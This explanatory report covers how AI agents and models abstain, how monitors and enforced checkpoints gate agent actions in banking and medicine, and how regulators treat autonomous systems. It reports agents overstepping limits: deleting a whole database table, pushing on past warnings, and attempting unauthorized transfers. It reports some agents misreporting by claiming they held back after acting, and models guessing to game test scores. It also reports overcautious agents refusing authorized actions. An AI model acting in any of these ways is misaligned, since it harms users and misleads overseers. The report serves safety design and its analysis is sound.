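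On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no new requirements for banks.

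Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) covers controls that are familiar from trading, including rate limits, circuit breakers and kill switches. It also covers systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing, as Knight's did. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks may need to monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

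Human approval is a weak control if there is too much to approve. An employee who has to check 1,000 of an agent's proposed payments in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The OCC's examiners may therefore ask whether reviewers have the time, information and authority to stop an action. A bank could instead let the agent make small payments without approval, cap the daily total, and send only large or unusual ones to a person. The bank would then know the most it could lose in a day, provided the cap worked and covered all its agents together.

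Such a cap doesn't cover customers' own agents. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* says lawmakers are concerned by reports that outside agents have taken unauthorized actions in people's bank accounts. Senator Ruben Gallego also warned that agents looking for risk could start a bank run. Each agent might be right to move its owner's savings out of a bank that looked weak, but if thousands did so at once, even a sound bank could run out of cash.

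## Do language models know when not to answer or act?

The agents that bank examiners are asking about usually run on a language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know" or asking a question, and developers can add a separate monitor. Both methods are harder to get right than a confidence threshold on a network that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal.

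### Free text and irreversible actions

Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of classes, a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The probability it gives to one phrasing is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 95%, the sentence has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even if every likely alternative would have meant the same thing. A low probability may therefore reflect doubt about a fact or only about the wording. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, found that this raw probability was too high for multiple-choice answers and too low for summaries and for tool calls, the structured commands that a model uses to operate other software.

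Text can also be partly wrong. A hospital discharge summary might contain forty correct statements and one wrong dose, and a single score for the whole summary won't show that the dose is the error.

A reader can reject a wrong sentence, but correcting the text doesn't reverse a payment an agent has sent or restore a record it has deleted. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) add in *Designing for Doubt* that uncertainty builds up over a task with many steps. If an agent guesses a customer's account number in step two, every later step depends on that guess, and the agent usually leaves no record of having guessed. They cite an example from Microsoft's AI red team, in which a user asked an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deleted the whole database table.

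### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so tuning a model for high scores teaches it to guess.

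Suppose two models can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. The first model abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, so it ranks higher despite giving 24 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer costs k points and the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × k on average. That is above zero only if

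p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The first model still scores 70, but the second drops to 76 − 72 = 4. A test would need a penalty of 99 points to require 99% confidence. This is Chow's rule with errors penalized in points.

When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, puts the older model slightly ahead. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

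Tests of agents have similar flaws. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that one well-known test checks only whether a database ends up in the right state, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that looks it up. They also cite research in which graders for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

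Changing the scores would remove a reason to guess. The model, or a monitor beside it, would still need a good estimate of p.

### Comparing repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimate uncertainty by having a model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

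semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a physician asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the model generates ten answers. If all ten give 4 grams, even in different words, the entropy is 0. If four give 4 grams, three give 3 grams, two give 2 grams and one gives 6 grams, the entropy is 1.28, and the system can abstain.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% when they didn't group the answers by meaning. The models were open and are now old.

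Semantic entropy detects confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. If the training data often repeated the same wrong dose, the model might give that dose ten times out of ten. The entropy would then be zero, and the method would miss the error. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a safety check in hospitals. That seems too optimistic unless something else catches the consistent mistakes.

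### Stated confidence and internal activations

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation, but its answer may be uninformative, as Ortiz found when he removed frames from videos.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. They compared each decision with the results of five real attempts and scored it from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to both kinds of decision. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, on math problems:

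| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, without extra training | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy over five answers | 0.75 |
| Share of five answers that agree | 0.78 |
| Asking the model after reinforcement learning | 0.80 |

The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correctly predicting whether it could solve a problem. The trained model did about as well as the two methods that need five full answers, without writing any. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues trained models to copy the right decision, the models kept on average only about a third of their ability in math and a fifth in science.

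The results were weaker in science, where models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 0.57 and 0.69. In math, Yang and colleagues counted a problem as solvable even if only one of the five attempts was right. That may be fine for choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one, but a hospital would need a much stricter standard.

Another method uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while generating an answer. Subramani and colleagues recorded the activations for answers they had already marked right or wrong, then trained a collection of decision trees to predict which new answers were right. They scored each method by its benefit to the user relative to that of a perfect judge, where 1 is perfect. For tool calls by a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, in uses where accepting an error does at least twice as much harm as rejecting a right answer,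 the raw probability scored 0.59, the best simple recalibration scored 0.72, and the activation-based method scored 0.82.

The trees take less than a ten-thousandth of a second per answer. In a test on another model's tool calls, 25 labelled examples were enough to beat simpler methods that used 1,000. But the activations hardly helped with short summaries of scientific papers, where every method, including the raw probability, scored 0.94 in the same costly uses. Most summaries probably failed the test, so rejecting nearly all of them was close to the best policy. The test also counted a summary as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, even if its facts were wrong.

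A bank or hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it would depend on the developer to offer a monitor that uses them.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions. Many of the questions had no known answer, lacked a necessary detail or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in math and science, where developers concentrate such training.

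This fits the argument about scoring, because reasoning training often rewards a correct final answer but gives no reward for saying that a problem can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that a reasoning model's internal state can show that a problem is unsolvable even when the model answers it anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues published their results before GPT-5 came out, so the scores don't describe current models. Researchers have since tested newer models on a harder test that requires them to act.

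### Agents that go on after a warning

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, banks and other settings. The second task in each pair is the same as the first except for one change that makes it wrong to continue, such as a missing verification tool or two records that contradict each other. To pass a pair, an agent has to complete the first task and, on the second, refuse or ask for clarification without taking the critical action. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore passes no pairs.

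They tested 17 models. The table shows the top four and three others.

| Model | Completed when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
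| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working, for instance when a tool failed. Agents abstained in 62.6% of those runs. In 27.6% they received the warning and continued anyway, in 8.6% they never came across it, and in 1.2% they acted before they could have seen it. A better detector of unusual inputs would do little for the runs where agents continued despite the warning, because it was already in the text the model had received.

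The agents were no more careful when a mistake would do more harm, contrary to Chow's rule. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only required a report.

In one task, a user asked for a transfer of $5 million from a personal checking account that held $4,825.33. GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send it, and only the simulated bank's balance check stopped them. In 2.6% of all runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back, so someone who read only the reply would not know there was anything to reverse.

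The scoring is strict in that an agent fails if it stops without explanation, even though it has done no damage. If these stops counted as passes, the best model would pass 74.7% of the pairs. A language model generated the tasks, but three reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed.

### Are newer models better?

GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the tasks it should have, compared with 75% for GPT-5, but it abstained on 61% of the tasks it should not have completed, compared with 70% for GPT-5. The newer model is more dangerous by the second measure. This could be because it is worse at recognizing when to stop or because it is more inclined to act.

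Liu and colleagues use a statistic called d′ to measure how well a model distinguishes tasks where it should stop from tasks where it shouldn't. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the model's tendency to stop on the first kind of task and its tendency to stop on the second. A model that can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero. GPT-4o scored 0.99, GPT-5 1.39 and GPT-5.5 1.78. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 2.06.

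GPT-5.5 is better than its predecessors at recognizing when to stop, which is the best evidence that newer models are narrowing the gap. Developers can change a model's inclination to act fairly easily, but recognizing when to stop is a harder skill. The trend isn't steady, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both scored about 1.2. DeepSeek's score barely changed between versions, from 1.27 to 1.32, while its newer model became more inclined to act. Large Claude and Gemini models also score higher than small, cheap ones, but the difference in size makes this weak evidence of progress over time.

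Even a score of 2.06 is far too low for dangerous actions. Suppose the model's tendency to stop followed one bell curve for tasks it should complete and another of the same width for cases where it should stop. Making it miss only 1% of the cases where it should stop would then also make it refuse about 60% of the tasks it should complete. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

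### Instructions and enforced checkpoints

The simplest way to make an agent more cautious is to instruct it to be. Liu and colleagues added instructions to check each request for gaps and contradictions and to refuse if anything was wrong. The share of pairs passed rose from 40% to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 37% to 58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the instructions made Claude Opus 4.7 too cautious. It abstained correctly on 93% of the tasks that called for abstention but completed only 56% of the others, so its share of passed pairs fell from 59% to 51%. Liu and colleagues also knew what kinds of problem the test contained when they wrote the instructions, and a bank would not know this about its customers' future requests.

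An enforced checkpoint is ordinary software between the model and its tools. The model can propose any action, but the software runs the action only if certain conditions hold. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built one with three checks:

1. Every field that the action requires has to be filled in.
2. The software has to confirm the current state of the system, and it tries up to five times.
3. A separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has authorized this particular action.

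The test used 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, something necessary was missing and the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything necessary and given permission. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of authorized actions completed.

| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Enforced checkpoint |
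|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorized actions, because it kept asking for permission the user had already given. With the checkpoint, it completed 22 and blocked more of the hazardous ones. For every model, the checkpoint blocked hazardous actions more often than the other conditions did, but Llama completed fewer authorized actions with it than with no policy.

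Some of the remaining 9% to 12% were not dangerous, because the agent refused without calling a tool and the checkpoint never ran. The evidence is preliminary. There were only 24 authorized scenarios, so each one shifts that group's result by about four percentage points. A language model expanded 24 originals into all 144 scenarios, so many are probably alike. The third check also relies on a language model, which can misjudge what a user has approved.

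### Payments and prescriptions

Checkpoints suit payments because a bank can list the conditions for a payment in advance. In one of the tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but still made an unauthorized $500 transfer. Software that released no money without a completed verification would have stopped both transfers, whatever the models wrote. With a daily cap on transfers added, it would work much like the controls on trading programs.

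This kind of checkpoint can verify that an account number is present, but not that it belongs to the right person. The 17 models also did worst on conflicting evidence, passing only 28% of those pairs on average. A bank therefore has to expect some wrong payments and set the cap at a loss it can bear.

Medicine has no equivalent of that cap, but checking answers against published evidence may catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system in which one model breaks a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model compares each condition with sentences from research papers, and the system abstains when the evidence doesn't clearly support or contradict the claim. The paper tests six language models on biomedical questions and scientific claims. Abstaining on the least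 certain cases substantially reduced errors while the system still answered a moderate share of cases. The choice of model made little difference to accuracy.

The confidence score depends on whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence, so a claim can score high even if the evidence for another essential condition is barely sufficient. The questions are also about published research, so the results don't show how the system would handle a patient's record.

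A checkpoint for prescriptions could require the patient's identity, a dose and a physician's approval. But the physician might miss a wrong dose in a fluent draft, just as radiologists in the mammography experiment often missed wrong suggestions. Pharmacy software that rejects any dose outside a drug's usual range would catch some of these errors without a language model.

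## What do regulators require before a network may decide alone?

Regulators of medicine, roads and aviation require different evidence at different times. The FDA reviews a medical device before a company can sell it. American road regulators mostly step in after something has gone wrong. Aviation authorities examine both the aircraft and how engineers developed its software. A good monitor or a safe way to abstain can help a company satisfy each of these regulators, but none of them accepts either as a substitute for evidence about the whole system.

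### Medical devices

The diabetic eye test that the FDA authorized in 2018 had no predecessor, so its maker had to show that a new kind of device was reasonably safe and effective. The trial's targets were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. The trial calculated both rates on patients whose photographs the system could read, and reported separately how many it could read. Abstaining on bad photographs therefore didn't count against the system, as long as it didn't happen too often. Later eye tests could take an easier route, called 510(k), by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

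Human oversight can remove the need for FDA review. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if the professionals can independently check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images.

Retraining a network can change its answers on any case, so a company might need a new application for each version. If the company agrees on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, it can release the updates the plan covers without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. For example, the maker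 of an eye test might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85%. Retraining it to detect a different disease would probably require a new review.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer has to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. This works better for a pump that stops than for a missed diagnosis. If an eye test clears a patient who loses some of her sight a year later, her doctor may never connect the two. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, which suggests it did not consider the existing reports sufficient.

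### Prescription renewals in Utah

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal in Utah's new AI program. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had described the program as letting AI renew prescriptions without a physician's involvement, but that was still only planned.

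The system comes from a company called Doctronic and covers about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The process, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has several points at which the system abstains:

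1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. If the names don't match or the system can't read the details, it declines the request.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician or other licensed provider.
3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It refers the case if the answers conflict, suggest a complication or fall outside its guidelines.
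4. Otherwise it recommends a renewal. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a doubtful renewal back to one.

Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterward. From then on they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Becker's Hospital Review gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients.)

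Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| | Physician saw no need for more checks | Physician wanted more checks | Total |
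|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System referred the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

By this measure, the system caught about 75% of the requests that needed a closer look and flagged 12% of the others. The 65 disputed renewals were not necessarily dangerous, since the physician often just wanted a recent lab result. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one physician rose to 97%. That share could not have fallen, because the second physician reviewed only disputed cases. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

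The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of dangerous renewals. The monthly samples would also be slow to reveal a rare fault. If one of 1,000 monthly renewals was dangerous, a 10% sample would catch one about every ten months.

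### Information the system doesn't have

A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected her pills, but not that her kidneys have since begun to fail. If she doesn't know or doesn't mention it, nothing in the conversation will prompt the system to refer her. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that full medical records matter most for long-term diseases, the kind the pilot covers.

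The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it, because around 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the program is meant to help. Instead, it proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would have to ask patients about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the program's drug list and to strike a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied liability for malpractice. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs from the list.

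In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with another company, Nolla Health, whose app writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterward. To move to the next phase, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and can't miss a single "hard stop", a patient who shouldn't have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). These criteria are clearer than the Doctronic proposal, which lists what to measure but gives no passing score. But meeting the zero-miss requirement wouldn't show that the app rarely misses hard stops. If 10 of the first 100 patients were hard stops and the app caught them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients.

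Utah can waive only its own rules, and the FDA keeps its authority over medical devices, according to Holland & Knight. But the agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A system that may one day renew heart drugs on its own has therefore faced less federal scrutiny than one that reads photographs of the eye.

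### Safety cases for vehicles

Vehicle engineers often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They break the main claim into smaller ones, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night", and support each with tests, analysis or records from the road. The National Academies committee notes that the argument holds only if the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered.

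UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Phil Koopman, the critic of robotaxi dashboards, led the drafting. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, but it calls for companies to track indicators that would show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For example, if a safety case assumes that the cars recognize closed lanes, each wrong entry into a construction zone counts against that assumption, even if nobody gets hurt. The standard also calls for independent assessment, because a company can easily overlook a gap in its own argument.

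Older standards such as ISO 26262 cover faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. In Uber's Tempe crash, for example, the software's designers hadn't planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under the standard, engineers classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazardous ones safe and discover as many of the unknown ones as they can. A runtime monitor helps with both, but only if it responds to situations its designers didn't think of.

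### Permission to drive

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, so a driverless car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval of its driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and seek a recall once cars are on the road.

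States decide which self-driving cars may use their roads. California requires a permit, and the company must certify that its cars won't drive themselves outside their stated operating domain and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. The state can also withdraw permission, as it did for Cruise in 2023 and for Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. But both companies had already certified their cars, and certification can't show whether a car will recognize an unplanned lane closure.

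Britain chose to require approval before self-driving vehicles can be used. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is sensible but hard to test without a crash rate for such drivers. The government planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027 and to permit small driverless taxi services earlier.

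Many other countries use United Nations vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available and ask for a handover before it reaches its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds and then begins to stop. Stopping is a sensible use of abstention here, since some drivers in simulators needed much longer than 10 seconds. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, due for a vote in June 2026, would require a safety case and monitoring in service.

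### Aircraft

Aviation has the most explicit rules for easing the requirements on software that a monitor checks. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the required rigor depends on how bad a failure would be. If an independent monitor can detect a dangerous output and shut the function off, engineers may develop the monitored software to the lower standard that applies to losing the function, but they must develop the monitor to the higher standard that applies to the dangerous output.

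If a network guides an aircraft to a runway, wrong guidance could cause a crash, but a pilot can respond to missing guidance by climbing away and trying again. A monitor that reliably caught wrong guidance would greatly reduce what engineers had to prove about the network. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested would not be reliable enough, because together they missed more than half of the errors.

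DO-178C also calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they can't do for a network's individual parameters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on an alternative since 2020. It sorts systems into those that assist a person, those that work in a team with one, and those that act with little or no supervision. Its March 2024 guidance covers the first two groups. Engineers have to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and monitor whether the system stays inside it. Where they can't fully explain a network's behavior, they can reduce the remaining risk with a monitor and a conventional backup.

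EASA turned this guidance into a formal proposal in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. A further proposal is meant to adapt it to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe). It focuses on networks that engineers train on labeled examples and then freeze before flight, and it was still a draft at the start of 2026. None of these documents yet gives a company a way to certify a network to fly passengers without a pilot's supervision.

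### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies one set of duties across many fields. It classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that detects financial fraud. Most of its requirements do not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft, because separate safety laws govern them.

The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The maker must also warn them that they may trust it too much, though the mammography experiment suggests that even experts find wrong suggestions hard to ignore. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the maker must state that level in the instructions. The system must also withstand errors and faults, and backup and fail-safe plans can count toward this requirement. The Act sets no maximum error rate and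 doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

A separate European privacy law restricts decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. A law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

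| Rules | Runtime monitors | Abstention and fallback | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Reviewed as part of the device | Can improve measured accuracy, at the cost of coverage | Can exempt some advisory software |
| Utah pilots | A condition of the agreement | Doubtful cases go to a physician | Reduced in stages |
| UN Regulation 157 | Required, including for the driver | The car must be able to stop itself | The driver must stay available |
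| Aviation rules and proposals | Can reduce the rigor required of other software | Counts if losing the function is safe | EASA's guidance so far assumes it |
| EU AI Act | Logging and monitoring after sale | Can count toward robustness | Required by design |

None of these rules sets the share of errors a monitor has to catch. A company has to justify its own figure to the authority, which judges whether the evidence is good enough.

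### Delay and trust

RAND argued against waiting for near-perfect driverless cars because delaying a system that is safer than people leads to more deaths. Utah's officials make a similar case for Doctronic. In their memorandum, they cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medication as prescribed. They add that pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills based on dispensing records alone, so demanding full records from an AI system would hold it to a higher standard.

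The figure of 125,000 deaths a year overstates what the pilot could achieve. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost. If the same share of deaths had that cause, it would account for 37,500 a year nationally and fewer than 400 in Utah. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those. Preventing them would still be worthwhile, but the state doesn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

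The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) argues that renewals often require a physician's judgment and aren't low-risk paperwork. The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Their review addresses the board's concern for now, but not for the later phases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that none of the five people then overseeing the program was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board, and Nolla met the board before its own pilot began.

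Another risk is that a cautious pilot expands once people are used to it. Michelle Mello of Stanford calls this "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs and says it can tune the system to approve more requests. Either change would make the earlier results less relevant.

Approval times only weakly support the view that regulators are the main cause of delay. The FDA reviewed the eye test in about three months. The test's maker, founded in 2010, had spent most of the time before that building the system and gathering evidence, some of which a careful hospital would have wanted anyway. Driverless taxis needed no federal approval of their software, but Google and Waymo took 11 years to offer a public service. The case for blaming regulators is stronger in aviation, because companies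 can't meet a standard that doesn't exist yet.

Light review also has drawbacks. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorized by the FDA had been recalled. There were 182 recalls in all, about 43% of them within a year of authorization. Many recalls are for minor problems, but devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. The robotaxi company Cruise never recovered from losing its California permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. The public may accept one company more easily if a regulator can stop another, though this comparison of two companies can't prove it.

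Approval also doesn't guarantee payment. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, proposed a separate payment category for medical software. Holland & Knight report that the category would cover 21 billing codes from 2027, including one for AI that detects diabetic eye disease. That would be nine years after the FDA authorized the first such test.
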